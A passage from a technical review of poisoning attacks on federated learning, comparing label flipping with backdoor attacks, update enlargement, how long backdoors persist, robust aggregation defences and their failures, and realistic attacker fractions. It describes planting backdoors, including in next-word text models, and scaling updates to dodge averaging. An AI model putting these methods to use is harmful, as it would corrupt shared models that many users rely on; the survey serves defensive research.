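With three malicious clients, the label flip's 12.6% rate amounts to 63 misclassified drawings, and the backdoor's 21.87% to about 984. The label-flip errors affect anyone who draws a similar circle, while the backdoor errors occur only when someone adds the pattern. The backdoor rate is also an average over nine classes. It could be near 100% for some and near zero for others, but the published figures do not include a rate for each class.

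#### Why frozen layers weaken the backdoor

Federated training in this experiment changed only the output layer. If an ordinary drawing has features $h$ and the pattern changes them to $h+v$, the output layer can distinguish the two only by $v$. A change of $\Delta w$ in the donut weights adds $\Delta w\cdot v$ to the pattern's effect on the donut score. When $v$ is small, the backdoor needs a large $\Delta w$, which also changes the donut score of ordinary drawings whose features overlap with $v$. When federated training changes every layer, malicious clients can make $v$ larger by training the earlier layers to detect the pattern.

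Wang and colleagues prove a related bound for the weights of a single layer. In their construction, a backdoor requires a larger weight change when its inputs are harder to distinguish from ordinary inputs in that layer.

This handicap was severe. Even with all ten clients malicious, and so no honest clients to dilute the updates, the backdoor succeeded on only 54.71% of drawings after 50 rounds. Part of the shortfall came from the short training. The success rate passed 50% in round 38 and was still rising at the end. With five malicious clients, it was also still rising, from 27.31% to 31.27% in the last ten rounds. The image preparation may have contributed too, because it trims the edges of each drawing by the equivalent of about 1.75 pixels, enough to cut into the outer edge of the pattern.

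### Current results with 10% of clients

Networks that train all of their layers are much easier to backdoor. In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark that runs many published backdoors under the same conditions, partly because earlier comparisons were unreliable. Most existing attack code, for example, added the trigger after the program had rescaled the image, which an attacker who supplies an ordinary image cannot do. One well-known attack became significantly weaker when they corrected an error in its code.

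In the main tests, the attacker controls 10% of the clients and poisons 20 of the 64 images in each training batch. The server picks clients at random and takes a plain average of their updates. For CIFAR-10 it picks 10 of 100 clients per round, so about a third of the rounds contain no malicious client. The second dataset, FEMNIST, contains handwritten letters and digits from 3,550 writers. The server picks 30 of them per round. The attack starts after the model has converged and lasts 300 rounds. Honest training then continues for another 300.

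The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) over the last 30 rounds of the attack, and the number of rounds after the attack ended in which ASR stayed above 50%. The malicious clients did not enlarge their updates in these tests.

| Trigger | ASR on CIFAR-10 | Later rounds above 50% | ASR on FEMNIST | Later rounds above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 58.2% | 263 | 65.2% | 48 |
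| Patch split among the clients | 37.8% | 0 | 0.2% | 0 |
| Rare natural images | 46.6% | 0 | 91.6% | 198 |
| Patch optimised against the model | 96.9% | 299 | 60.1% | 40 |
| Changes generated by a second network | 100.0% | 299 | 97.6% | 299 |

Label flipping has a much smaller effect than a backdoor attack by the same fraction of clients. In Tolpegin and colleagues' experiments, flipping labels on 10% of clients lowered source-class recall on CIFAR-10 by 6 to 10 points. The backdoor and label-flipping experiments used different networks, data splits and attack timing, but those differences are unlikely to account for such a large gap.

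In the benchmark, 10% of clients were malicious and 31% of their images were poisoned, so triggered images made up about 3% of the training data. That was enough for an ASR of 58.2% with a fixed patch, while Perifanis and Pavlidis got 31.27% from 10% with the frozen network. The benchmark had six times as many attack rounds, which probably explains some of the difference, and its trainable earlier layers probably explain some of the rest.

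The rows for the two datasets show that the attack's success depends heavily on the trigger. When each malicious client trained on only a fragment of the patch, the attack was weaker on CIFAR-10 and failed completely on FEMNIST. The paper that introduced split triggers had reported that they beat a single patch. Dao and colleagues attribute the difference to that paper's assumption that all attackers take part in the same rounds. When clients are selected at random, the fragments arrive at different times, and the model has less chance to combine them.

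The 100% in the last row overstates the effect of poisoning. The second network learns to alter images in ways that push them towards the target class, and on CIFAR-10 these changes already fooled the model up to 60% of the time before any client had poisoned it. As with label flipping, the result needs to be compared with the rate before poisoning. The fixed patch gives a cleaner measure of a planted backdoor, because an unpoisoned model is unlikely to associate a small patch with one particular class.

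The benchmark keeps the malicious fraction at 10%, so it does not show how few clients would be enough. Evidence for smaller fractions comes mostly from older work, much of which also used enlarged updates.

### Enlarged updates

A client that only poisons its data has a limited say in the average. If ten clients train in a round and the server weights them equally, each update counts for a tenth. A client that breaks the rules can multiply its update by some factor $\lambda$ before sending it. With $n$ clients in the round, one of them malicious, the new model is

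$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\frac{1}{n}\Big(\lambda\,\Delta_{\text{mal}}+\sum_{\text{honest}}\Delta_k\Big)$$

where $\Delta$ is a client's update. An honest client has $\lambda=1$. As $\lambda$ approaches $n$, the multiplication cancels the division, and the malicious update enters the model at full strength. If the model has nearly converged, the honest updates are small and partly cancel each other, so the new shared model is close to the malicious client's own copy. One client in one round can then be enough. García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2025), in *Krum Federated Chain (KFC)*, give the same derivation for a server that scales the average by a learning rate.

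If malicious clients enlarge their updates by a factor of $\lambda$, the earlier calculation uses $\lambda u$ in place of $u$, which divides the threshold by $\lambda$. In the example, a tenfold enlargement lowers the threshold from 4% to 0.4%.

Claiming to hold more data has a similar effect when the server weights clients by dataset size, because the server can't see the data to check the claim. Krauß and Dmitrienko (2023), in *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations*, weight all clients equally for this reason, as do Dao and colleagues.

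A client could also enlarge an update trained on relabelled airplanes, but the attack would then be model poisoning, and honest clients would start correcting the airplane errors in the next round. Enlargement helps a backdoor more because honest training does less to remove it. Many backdoor experiments include enlargement by default. Eslami Abyane and colleagues, for instance, multiply backdoor updates by ten, whereas their label-flipping clients only change labels. Comparing the two attacks in such a study mixes the effect of the trigger with that of the multiplication.

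#### The founding experiments, 2018 to 2020

Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced this form of attack in 2018. On CIFAR-10, with 100 clients and ten per round, one malicious client raised the success rate to almost 100% in a single round. It had no success when it only poisoned its data. In repeated attacks over 100 rounds, attackers who enlarged their updates did as well with 1% of clients as attackers who only poisoned their data did with 20%.

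For next-word prediction with about 80,000 clients, an attacker who enlarged the updates needed eight clients, or 0.01%, to reach a 50% success rate. The paper gives two figures for poisoned data alone: 2.5% of clients in the results, and 400 clients, or 0.5%, in the introduction. Enlarging the updates therefore reduced the number of clients needed by a factor of between 50 and 250.

These ratios depend on the set-up. In the CIFAR-10 runs, the server applied only a tenth of the average update each round, so one client's update had a weight of one hundredth. This slowed data poisoning, which had only 100 rounds to work, but did not affect an attacker who could multiply their update by 100. The success rate was also measured on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of just three held-out photographs, a much narrower target than the whole class that a label flip has to work on.

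Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) targeted even less, a single image, in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*. One malicious client out of ten tried to make a clothing-image classifier label a particular sandal as a sneaker. By enlarging its update, the client got the model to do so with high confidence after three rounds, while the model remained accurate on other images. Mislabelled data alone did not work, even when the malicious client had about as many mislabelled examples as a client's whole dataset. Bagdasaryan and colleagues object that this version of the attack causes rapid forgetting, so the malicious client has to take part in every round.

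Sun and colleagues were more sceptical that a few malicious clients could succeed. They let honest clients hold correctly labelled copies of the targeted digits, which is realistic for a natural feature. They tested malicious fractions of 3.3% and 0.33%, or one attacker in every round and one in every tenth round. They found that the attack weakened when the fraction fell below 1%, even with enlarged updates, and concluded that reasonable success takes a large number of malicious clients.

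This is consistent with the finding that one client can be enough. A single enlarged update can briefly install a backdoor, but if training on honest clients' examples erases it, the attacker has to keep sending malicious updates, and how often it can do so depends on how many clients it controls.

Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing inputs that honest clients did not have. They reported success with 0.5% to 1% of clients, which is one or two of the 200 in their CIFAR-10 simulation. Some of their attacks changed only the training data, so enlargement is not always necessary at these fractions. Malicious clients that took part less often planted the backdoor more slowly, but they still succeeded if training lasted long enough, as the calculation predicts when $r$ is close to zero.

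#### Enlargement in the current benchmark

Dao and colleagues confirm that enlarging malicious updates makes a backdoor attack much more effective under plain averaging. On CIFAR-10, the fixed patch reached an attack success rate of 58.2% after 300 rounds of attack without enlargement, and 99.4% when the malicious clients took part in only one round and enlarged their updates. On handwritten characters, the corresponding rates were 65.2% and 87.6%. The attacker still controlled 10% of the clients, so these runs do not retest the claim about a single client.

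Backdoor attacks on text models had similar results. One attack made a next-word model complete "pasta from Astoria tastes" with "delicious", and another changed how a model judged the sentiment of tweets. Both used enlarged updates from 10% of clients and kept the success rate above 95%. The sentiment model lost more than three points of ordinary accuracy when the attack began, so users can sometimes notice the effect of an enlarged update.

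### After the attack stops

Once label flipping ends, source-class recall recovers almost at once or within 30 to 50 rounds, because every airplane image on an honest node helps to correct the model. A backdoor can last far longer. In the benchmark, the fixed patch on CIFAR-10 still worked more than half of the time 263 rounds after the attack. The strongest triggers still worked more than 50% of the time when the experiment ended, so their lifetime is unknown. In the text experiments with enlarged updates, success rates stayed above 95% for 200 rounds after the attack.

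However, the same kind of patch lasted only 48 rounds on FEMNIST. Dao and colleagues suggest that a fixed patch depends on a memorised link between one pattern and one class, and that ordinary training gradually weakens this link.

They expect backdoors based on rare natural images to last longer. Their FEMNIST results are consistent with this, at 198 rounds compared with 48. On CIFAR-10 the lifetime for rare images was zero, but this is weak evidence about forgetting, because a backdoor counted as surviving only while its success rate stayed above 50%, and the rate had barely reached 50% during the attack.

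Natural triggers fade faster when honest clients have similar data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that the striped-wall backdoor outlasted the green-car backdoor. They suspect this is because green cars look more like the cars in the honest data, so ordinary training overwrites that backdoor sooner.

The server's learning rate also affects how long a backdoor survives, because a higher rate moves the shared model further in each round. Dao and colleagues found that a higher rate made the fixed patch succeed faster during the attack and disappear faster afterwards. With a rate of 0.1, the backdoor took longer to establish and longer to disappear. A server operator who lowers the rate to slow the planting of a backdoor therefore also slows recovery.

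### When "backdoor" includes label flipping

Some papers use "backdoor" for any attack with a chosen wrong answer. Sun and colleagues, Krauß and Dmitrienko, and García-Márquez and colleagues all treat "targeted" and "backdoor" as synonyms. García-Márquez and colleagues define the attacker's goal as a model $\hat m$ that follows a hidden rule $m^*$ on a set of inputs $X^*$ and the correct rule $m$ everywhere else:

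$$\hat m(x)=\begin{cases}m^*(x) & \text{if } x\in X^*\\ m(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The formula describes a pixel backdoor if $X^*$ is the set of images with a white patch, and the label flip if $X^*$ is the set of all airplanes and $m^*$ always outputs "bird". It leaves out how much the honest clients' data teaches the model about $X^*$, which largely determines how many malicious clients an attacker needs. A claim that a single client can plant a backdoor therefore does not mean that one client can turn a whole class into another by changing labels.

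The table compares the attacks under plain or weighted averaging.

| | Label flipping | Backdoor with poisoned data only | Backdoor with enlarged updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the threshold | The relabelled share of the source class | How detectable the trigger is, the share of triggered data, and how fast honest training erases the effect | The same, but enlargement offsets the dilution |
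| Clients needed | 24% to 43% for half of the class to be lost, in five of six flips on equal IID data | 10% for an ASR of 58% with a fixed patch (Dao and colleagues); 50% for an ASR of 31% with frozen layers (Perifanis and Pavlidis) | One client in one round (Bagdasaryan and colleagues); repeated participation if honest clients hold correct examples (Sun and colleagues) |
| Effect on ordinary accuracy | Up to about 10 points when the source is one of ten equal classes | At most 0.8 points (Perifanis and Pavlidis) | Little or none in most tests; an initial loss of over 3 points in one text model (Dao and colleagues) |
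| Persistence after the attack stops | Recovery almost at once or within 30 to 50 rounds | For a fixed patch, 48 to 263 rounds above 50% (Dao and colleagues) | At least 200 rounds in text models (Dao and colleagues); gradual decline for image triggers (Bagdasaryan and colleagues) |
| Must the attacker alter test inputs? | No | Yes for a pixel pattern, no for a natural feature | Yes for a pixel pattern, no for a natural feature |

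## How other ways of combining updates change the number needed

The thresholds above mostly come from servers that average every update. A server can instead ignore extreme values, limit the size of updates, compare them with an update computed on clean data, or exclude clients whose updates look suspicious. Researchers designed many of these methods to stop clients that send arbitrary numbers. Label flipping is a weaker attack but can be harder to spot, because the client trains normally. In the cat-to-dog test by Jebreel and colleagues, the honest and poisoned updates differed in overall size by less than 0.005% (351,123 versus 351,107).

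### Medians, trimmed means and size limits

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of the clients' changes for each parameter separately. A trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest. Suppose ten clients return these changes to one of the bird weights, with the three malicious clients last:

−0.3, −0.3, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2, −0.1, −0.1, +0.8, +0.8, +0.8

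The honest clients' average is −0.20, but the average of all ten is +0.10, so plain averaging moves the weight in the wrong direction. The median and a trimmed mean that drops three values from each end are both −0.15.

Both rules give each client one vote, however much data it holds. In the earlier ten-client federation, clients 1 and 2 together held 70% of the source class but would have two of the ten votes, while clients 6 to 10 together held 10% and would have five. Under these rules, the malicious fraction $m$ therefore matters more than the relabelled share $q$, and an attacker gains more from corrupting many small clients than a few large ones.

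The median works poorly when few clients hold the source class, even if no client is malicious. If only two clients in ten have airplanes, the other eight send updates that lower the airplane score, and the median update lowers it too. Jebreel and colleagues tested an extreme case, with 100 clients that each held a single digit. With no malicious clients, the standard deviation of source-class accuracy during training was 2.5 times its mean under the median, compared with 0.27 times under plain averaging.

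Krum compares whole updates and keeps the one closest to its neighbours, while Multi-Krum averages several such updates. In a large network, a label flip barely changes the whole update, so closeness is a weak sign that a client is honest. On IID MNIST with a network of 22,000 parameters, Jebreel and colleagues found that the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum all withstood a flip from 7 to 1 with up to 40% of clients malicious. Plain averaging also did well in that test, so the robust rules added little protection. On IID CIFAR-10 with 11 million parameters, all three rules did worse as the malicious fraction grew. Jebreel and colleagues attribute this to the size of the model, though the images were also harder to classify.

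Norm clipping shrinks any update longer than a set limit. It works against a backdoor client that multiplies its update by ten, but a label-flipping update of ordinary length passes through unchanged.

Sameera K. M. and colleagues measured source-class recall under several of these rules, using non-IID data and 50 clients, half of which took part in each round. The table gives their results when malicious clients, 25% of the total, joined after five clean rounds. FLAME groups similar models, discards outliers, clips the rest and adds noise. GShield is their own defence.

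| Rule | Recall, clothing images | Recall, handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 80.5% | 86.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 88.8% | 85.0% |
| Median | 83.5% | 85.7% |
| FLAME | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| GShield | 92.3% | 97.9% |

On one of the two network-traffic datasets, recall was below 0.3% under the first four rules, while GShield kept it at about 77%. An attacker may therefore need far fewer than half of the clients, even against a robust rule. But these tables include no attacked run with plain averaging, so they cannot show whether the four older rules helped at all.

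GShield uses the first 5 to 15 rounds to learn how similar honest clients' output-layer gradients usually are. It fits a normal distribution to the similarity scores and later excludes any client whose score is too far from the mean. The method assumes that no attacker is present in those early rounds. An attacker who joins at the start could distort the fitted distribution.

### Looking at the source and target outputs

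A label flip is much easier to see in the output weights for the two affected classes, where Jebreel and colleagues found that honest and poisoned updates pointed 115 degrees apart. In 2020, Tolpegin and colleagues built a defence that uses these weights. The server takes the output weights for the suspected source class from each update and uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which clients differ most. It then excludes clients that lie apart from the majority. This defence requires knowing which class is under attack or trying each class in turn, and it was tested only on IID data and fairly simple models.

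Jebreel and colleagues developed a defence, later named LFighter, that does not require knowing the class. The server adds up the sizes of all clients' gradients for each output and takes the two outputs with the largest totals as the probable source and target. It then sorts the clients into two groups by their gradients at those outputs. It scores each group by multiplying the group's share of the clients by a measure of how widely its members' gradients spread. The server discards the group with the lower score, on the reasoning that attackers are usually fewer and more alike than honest clients.

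This worked well in their own tests, even with 50% of clients malicious, when the groups are equal in size and can be told apart only by their spread. For clients that each hold a single class, they use a different grouping method that allows more than two groups.

On IID or mildly uneven data, the server always discards one of the two groups, even when every client is honest. If honest clients' data differs a lot, the discarded group may contain the only examples of some class.

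### Checking updates against clean data

FLTrust, introduced in 2021, requires the server to hold a small set of correctly labelled examples, called the root set. In each round the server trains its own copy of the model on the root set and obtains a reference update $\Delta_0$. Client $k$, with update $\Delta_k$, gets a trust score based on the angle between the two:

$$s_k=\max\left(0,\;\frac{\Delta_k\cdot\Delta_0}{\|\Delta_k\|\,\|\Delta_0\|}\right)$$

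The score is 1 if the two updates point the same way and 0 if the angle between them is 90 degrees or more. The server rescales all client updates to the length of $\Delta_0$ and averages them, weighted by their trust scores. A client therefore gains nothing by enlarging its update or claiming to hold more data.

Perifanis and Pavlidis repeated their sketch experiment with FLTrust, using the same malicious clients and a root set of 1,000 sketches. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) after 50 rounds and the malicious clients' combined weight in the average.

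| Malicious clients | Attack | ASR, plain averaging | ASR, FLTrust | Weight, plain averaging | Weight, FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | Label flip | 12.6% | 0.8% | 34.3% | 19.0% |
| 3 of 10 | Backdoor | 21.9% | 1.8% | 34.3% | 18.2% |
| 5 of 10 | Label flip | 0.6% | 0.6% | 50.1% | 39.8% |
| 5 of 10 | Backdoor | 31.3% | 4.0% | 50.1% | 26.6% |
| 10 of 10 | Label flip | 97.8% | 97.8% | 100% | 100% |
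| 10 of 10 | Backdoor | 54.7% | 50.2% | 100% | 100% |

FLTrust never excluded a client in these runs. With three label-flipping clients, the average trust score was 0.23 for malicious clients and 0.41 for honest ones. Most of a malicious client's sketches still had correct labels, so most of its update agreed with the reference. The malicious clients' share of the total weight fell from 34.3% to 19.0%. With equal weights, three clients out of ten would have had 30%, so ignoring dataset size accounts for about 4 points of the fall and lower trust for the other 11.

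When all ten clients were malicious, FLTrust had only poisoned updates to average, because the reference update sets the scores and the lengths but enters the average only if every score is zero. The label flip's ASR passed 50% in round 9 instead of round 6 and ended at the same level.

Under FLTrust, the ASR of the backdoor with five malicious clients was still rising slowly, from 3.0% in round 40 to 4.0% in round 50, so longer training might weaken the protection. The test also favoured the defence because the root set came from the same source as the test images and the attackers did not adapt to the rule. The label-flip results are weak evidence that FLTrust helps, since the only partial attack that worked under plain averaging had an ASR of just 12.6%.

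### Six defences against 40% malicious clients

The *AntiFLipper* experiments are a harder test because 40% of the clients swap labels between paired classes, which brings accuracy under plain averaging down to between 42% and 50%. The AntiFLipper defence relies on the clients' own reports. Before training, each client tests the current model on its local data and reports how many examples of each class it holds and how many the model gets right. A client with flipped labels will usually report low accuracy, since a good model disagrees with its labels. But an honest client with many hard examples will also report low accuracy, so the server adjusts for the mix of classes:

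$$r_j=a_j-\sum_k \pi_{jk}\hat A_k$$

Here $a_j$ is the accuracy that client $j$ reports, $\pi_{jk}$ is the share of its examples in class $k$, and $\hat A_k$ is the model's accuracy on class $k$, estimated from all clients' reports, weighted by trust. If the model gets 90% of trucks and 60% of cats right, a client with 20% trucks and 80% cats should report 66%. A client that reports much less loses trust. The server also checks whether each client's output-layer update points in roughly the same direction as the median update. It excludes clients that repeatedly fail these checks, up to 40% of all clients.

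The table shows CIFAR-10 results averaged over three seeds. "Honest excluded" is the share of honest clients that the defence removed or gave zero weight.

| Rule | Accuracy, non-IID | ASR, non-IID | Attackers excluded, non-IID | Honest excluded, non-IID | Accuracy, IID | Honest excluded, IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 44.2% | 32.8% | None | None | 42.1% | None |
| Median | 57.9% | 16.7% | Not applicable | Not applicable | 62.9% | Not applicable |
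| Multi-Krum | 60.8% | 12.5% | 75% | 33% | 72.9% | 17% |
| FLAME | 56.9% | 17.7% | 42% | 17% | 71.1% | 8% |
| LFighter | 59.0% | 15.2% | 46% | 8% | 73.2% | 0% |
| FLTrust | 69.2% | 5.2% | 92% | 44% | 63.1% | 50% |
| AntiFLipper | 72.0% | 3.2% | 100% | 0% | 73.3% | 0% |

On IID data, four of the defences raised accuracy above 70%, so corrupting 40% of the clients was no longer enough for a serious attack. LFighter found every attacker on IID data, although it examines only two outputs and this attack changes all ten. On moderately uneven data, it found fewer than half of the attackers, and its accuracy varied by 13 points between seeds.

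FLTrust did much worse than in the sketch experiment. It rejected about half of the honest clients, and a variant that avoids rescaling the network's normalisation statistics reached only 57.8% on non-IID data. The server had 100 clean images to guide a network with 11.2 million parameters, whereas Perifanis and Pavlidis had 1,000 sketches for an output layer with 12,810 parameters. A noisier reference update probably explains part of the difference.

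Wrongly excluding honest clients lowers accuracy, and so does correctly excluding attackers whose data is mostly good. When the malicious clients flipped only a quarter of their labels, AntiFLipper again found all of them, but its accuracy was 72.1%, compared with 73.6% for plain averaging. The attack was too weak to do much harm, and excluding the attackers also discarded the three quarters of their data that had correct labels. When 10% of clients were malicious and flipped all their labels, accuracy was 74.1% with AntiFLipper and 74.3% with plain averaging. At 30%, it was 72.4% with AntiFLipper and 61.0% with plain averaging.

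#### Falsified reports and strong skew

A malicious client can also report a misleading accuracy by testing the model on its original labels and then training on flipped ones. On moderately uneven data, the check on the direction of updates still caught every such client. When each class was concentrated on a few clients, AntiFLipper caught only one of 24 attackers across the three seeds, and its accuracy was 43.1%, no better than the 43.8% of plain averaging.

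Comparing a class's accuracy with the value the server expects fails if malicious clients hold most of the examples of that class, because their own reports largely determine the expected value. Looking for unusual updates also fails when honest updates point in such different directions that a poisoned one does not stand out.

With honest reports, AntiFLipper found 23 of the 24 attackers on this skewed data and excluded no honest clients. A simpler feedback method, which compares the reported accuracies without adjusting for the mix of classes, excluded an average of 18.3 of 20 honest clients when there was no attack, and accuracy fell to 16.3%.

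### Why the plain mean can be more robust

Peng, Li and Ling (2024) proved in *Mean Aggregator Is More Robust than Robust Aggregators Under Label Poisoning Attacks* that plain averaging can have a better guarantee than robust rules when honest clients differ greatly. They compared how far each rule can move the model from what the honest clients would learn without the attackers.

Let $f(x)$ be the average loss of the honest clients for a model with parameters $x$, and $\nabla f(x)$ its gradient, which is zero where honest training would stop. The result uses four quantities:

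- $\delta$ is the fraction of clients with poisoned labels, the same as $m$ if every malicious client flips labels.
- $A$ is the largest distance between a poisoned client's gradient and $\nabla f(x)$.
- $\xi$ is the largest distance between an honest client's gradient and $\nabla f(x)$, so it measures how much honest clients differ.
- $\rho$ measures the quality of a robust rule. The output of the rule must lie within $\rho$ times the largest distance between any honest update and the honest average.

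Suppose that all clients take part in every round and send one gradient computed on all of their data. After $T$ rounds with a small enough step size $\gamma$, the best model found, $\hat x$, satisfies

$$\|\nabla f(\hat x)\|^2\le\frac{8\,(f(x^0)-f^*)}{\gamma T}+10\,\delta^2A^2\quad\text{for the plain mean,}$$

$$\|\nabla f(\hat x)\|^2\le\frac{8\,(f(x^0)-f^*)}{\gamma T}+10\,\rho^2\xi^2\quad\text{for a robust rule,}$$

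where $x^0$ is the starting model and $f^*$ is a lower limit on the loss. The first term shrinks to zero with more rounds, but the second remains.

The mean has a lasting error because the average of all gradients is $(1-\delta)$ times the honest average plus $\delta$ times the poisoned average. This average can differ from the honest one by at most $\delta A$. For a robust rule, the definition of $\rho$ limits the difference to $\rho\xi$.

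A robust rule can't make $\rho$ as small as it likes, because it doesn't know which clients are honest. Suppose nine of ten clients send 0, one sends 1, and one of the ten is malicious. If the malicious client sent the 1, the honest clients agree exactly, so the rule has to return 0. But if the malicious client sent one of the zeros, the honest average is 1/9 and the furthest honest update is 8/9 away from it. The error is then an eighth of that distance, so $\rho$ is at least 0.125. In general, a robust rule requires $\delta<1/2$ and

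$$\rho\ge\min\left\{\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta},\,1\right\}$$

The table shows the lasting error, without the common factor of 10, for $A=10$ and the smallest $\rho$ that this limit allows.

| Poisoned fraction $\delta$ | Difference between honest clients $\xi$ | Plain mean, $\delta^2A^2$ | Robust rule, $\rho^2\xi^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 10 | 1.00 | 1.56 |
| 30% | 2 | 9.00 | 2.25 |
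| 30% | 10 | 9.00 | 56.25 |

A good robust rule has a much smaller error than the mean when honest clients are similar, but a larger one when they differ as much as the poisoned clients do. For $\delta$ up to a third, the two errors are equal at $\xi=(1-2\delta)A$, which is 8 when $\delta$ is 10% and 4 when it is 30%.

This comparison is possible for label flipping because a client that changes only labels can't scale its gradient freely, which keeps $A$ finite. An attacker who writes updates directly can make $A$ arbitrarily large, and the mean then has no guarantee. Strongly uneven data makes $\xi$ large, because an honest client with only airplanes pulls the model about as far from the average as a client with wrong labels does. A robust rule will discard some of these honest clients because their updates are unusual, while the mean keeps them.

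These are upper limits, and actual rules may do better or worse than the table suggests. For the trimmed mean with one poisoned client in ten, Peng and colleagues can prove a $\rho$ of 1.125 rather than 0.125. This makes its guaranteed error at $\xi=2$ 5.06, which is worse than the mean's.

#### What the bound leaves out

The result bounds the error in the gradient but not how often the model confuses one class with another. At the balance point derived earlier, the model gives clear source images a source probability of $1-q$. The honest gradient on those images is proportional to $q$, so its square grows smoothly, like the term $\delta^2A^2$, even as $q$ passes one half and the predictions for the whole class change. A rule with a smaller gradient error can therefore still produce a model that misclassifies the source class.

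#### Experiments with one poisoned client in ten

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with ten clients, one of them poisoned. The poisoned client either changed each label $b$ to $9-b$ or gave each image the label that the current model considered least likely. Both attacks relabel every class, not just one source class. On IID data, nearly all the rules performed almost as well as training without an attack. When each client held a single class, every rule performed worse than attack-free training, but the plain mean did best and the trimmed mean failed.

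In that last setting, the poisoned client held every example of its class, so $q$ was 100% for that class and no aggregation rule could have protected it. The mean performed better overall because it preserved more accuracy on the other nine classes.

In an extended version whose title adds *on Distributed Heterogeneous Data*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) proved that errors of the same form persist when clients use random samples of their data and average their gradients over several steps. In tests with two and three poisoned clients out of ten, the mean was still generally the best rule when each client held only one class.

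The extension shows how much of the accuracy lost under robust rules is due to the rules themselves. On the most uneven version of MNIST, accuracy without any flipped labels was 94.6% for the mean, 86.8% for LFighter and 80.1% for the trimmed mean. When the poisoned client flipped all of its labels, these fell to 85.1%, 81.6% and 72.6%. The attack reduced the mean's accuracy the most, but discarding honest data had already made the other two less accurate than the mean.

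On somewhat less uneven data, LFighter did better with an attack (93.7%) than without one (86.2%). It always discards a group of clients, and during the attack it probably discarded the group containing a label flipper.

### Which data favour which rule

The claim that robust rules help and the claim that the mean is more robust come from different data. Both studies drew random class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, whose concentration parameter sets how unevenly the data is split among clients. A value of 1 gives a moderately uneven split, and 0.01 leaves most of each class with very few clients. The table compares accuracy when malicious clients flip all of their labels.

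| Experiment | Malicious clients | Data | Plain mean | Median or trimmed mean | LFighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AntiFLipper*, CIFAR-10 | 40% | IID | 42.1% | 62.9% | 73.2% |
| *AntiFLipper*, CIFAR-10 | 40% | Parameter 1 | 44.2% | 57.9% | 59.0% |
| *AntiFLipper*, CIFAR-10 | 40% | Parameter 0.1 | 43.8% | Not reported | 41.6% |
| Peng and colleagues, MNIST | 10% | Parameter 1 | 94.2% | 92.7% | 94.3% |
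| Peng and colleagues, MNIST | 10% | Parameter 0.1 | 83.3% | 80.5% | 94.5% |
| Peng and colleagues, MNIST | 10% | Parameter 0.01 | 85.1% | 72.6% | 81.6% |

Robust rules clearly outperform plain averaging when the data is IID or moderately uneven and many clients are malicious. As the data becomes more uneven, this advantage shrinks and eventually reverses. In the *AntiFLipper* runs with a parameter of 0.1, LFighter and FLTrust both ended below plain averaging, but accuracy varied by about 10 points between seeds, so the order is uncertain. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, the mean was the best rule against full flipping only at a parameter of 0.01. It was also best with milder unevenness when the poisoned client flipped fewer of its labels, because that makes $A$ smaller.

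The type of robust rule also matters. The trimmed mean did worse than the plain mean at all three levels in the table, whereas LFighter did worse only at the most extreme level. A defence that looks for specific traces of label flipping can tolerate more variety among honest clients than one that treats every extreme value as suspect.

If clients hold similar data, robust aggregation rules can raise the share of clients that a label flipper must control, perhaps to nearly half. If only a few clients hold each class, the same rules may do more harm than the attack, and an attacker who controls those few clients can still corrupt the class under any of them.

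## How many clients an attacker could control in practice

Whether an attacker can reach these fractions depends heavily on the size of the federation. In a cross-device federation, the clients are phones or other consumer devices. They can number from a few thousand to several billion, and the server picks a small fraction of them for each round. In a cross-silo federation, the clients are at most about a hundred organisations, such as banks or hospitals, and all of them normally train in every round.

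The table converts percentages of malicious clients into numbers of clients. The last column uses 24%, the smallest percentage at which any class lost half its recall in Tolpegin and colleagues' experiments.

| Federation | 0.01% | 0.1% | 10% | 24% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 organisations | Less than one | Less than one | 1 | 3 |
| 100 organisations | Less than one | Less than one | 10 | 24 |
| 1 million phones | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 240,000 |
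| 1 billion phones | 100,000 | 1 million | 100 million | 240 million |

### The case for very small fractions

In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that research on poisoning made unrealistic assumptions about deployed systems. Earlier work on attacks that lower overall accuracy assumed that 20% to 50% of clients were malicious. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so controlling even 25% would mean controlling 250 million Android devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed limits of 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. The data poisoning limit is higher because an attacker can feed a device bad data without breaking into its software. Both limits are based on surveys of the field and discussions among specialists, not measurements.

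The argument for these limits is mainly about cost. An attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and remove their software restrictions, rent a botnet (a network of hijacked devices), or build one by compromising a popular app. They would then have to evade anti-malware scans and Android's checks for tampered devices, and might need engineers to keep up with changes in the training software. Anyone with that much access could make money more directly through bank fraud, advertising fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer could control a double-digit percentage of clients, but would probably also control the server and have no need to poison clients.

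These costs are per device, but the limits are percentages of all clients, so the total cost depends on the size of the federation. At $25 a phone, 0.1% of a billion clients costs $25 million and 10% costs $2.5 billion. In a federation of 10,000 phones, 10% costs $25,000. The argument is therefore convincing for Gboard but much weaker for an app with a few thousand users.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, also criticise unrealistic attacks, but they consider it practical for an attacker to control 1% to 10% of clients. That range is 10 to 100 times the earlier limit for data poisoning, and they don't derive it from attack costs either. In their simulations of 100 clients, 1% is a single client.

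They also argue that random selection makes sustained attacks almost impossible. If the server picks a tenth of the clients each round, a particular client has a 0.001% chance of being picked five times in a row. But an attacker who controls ten of the 100 clients will have at least one of them picked in each of five consecutive rounds about 13% of the time.

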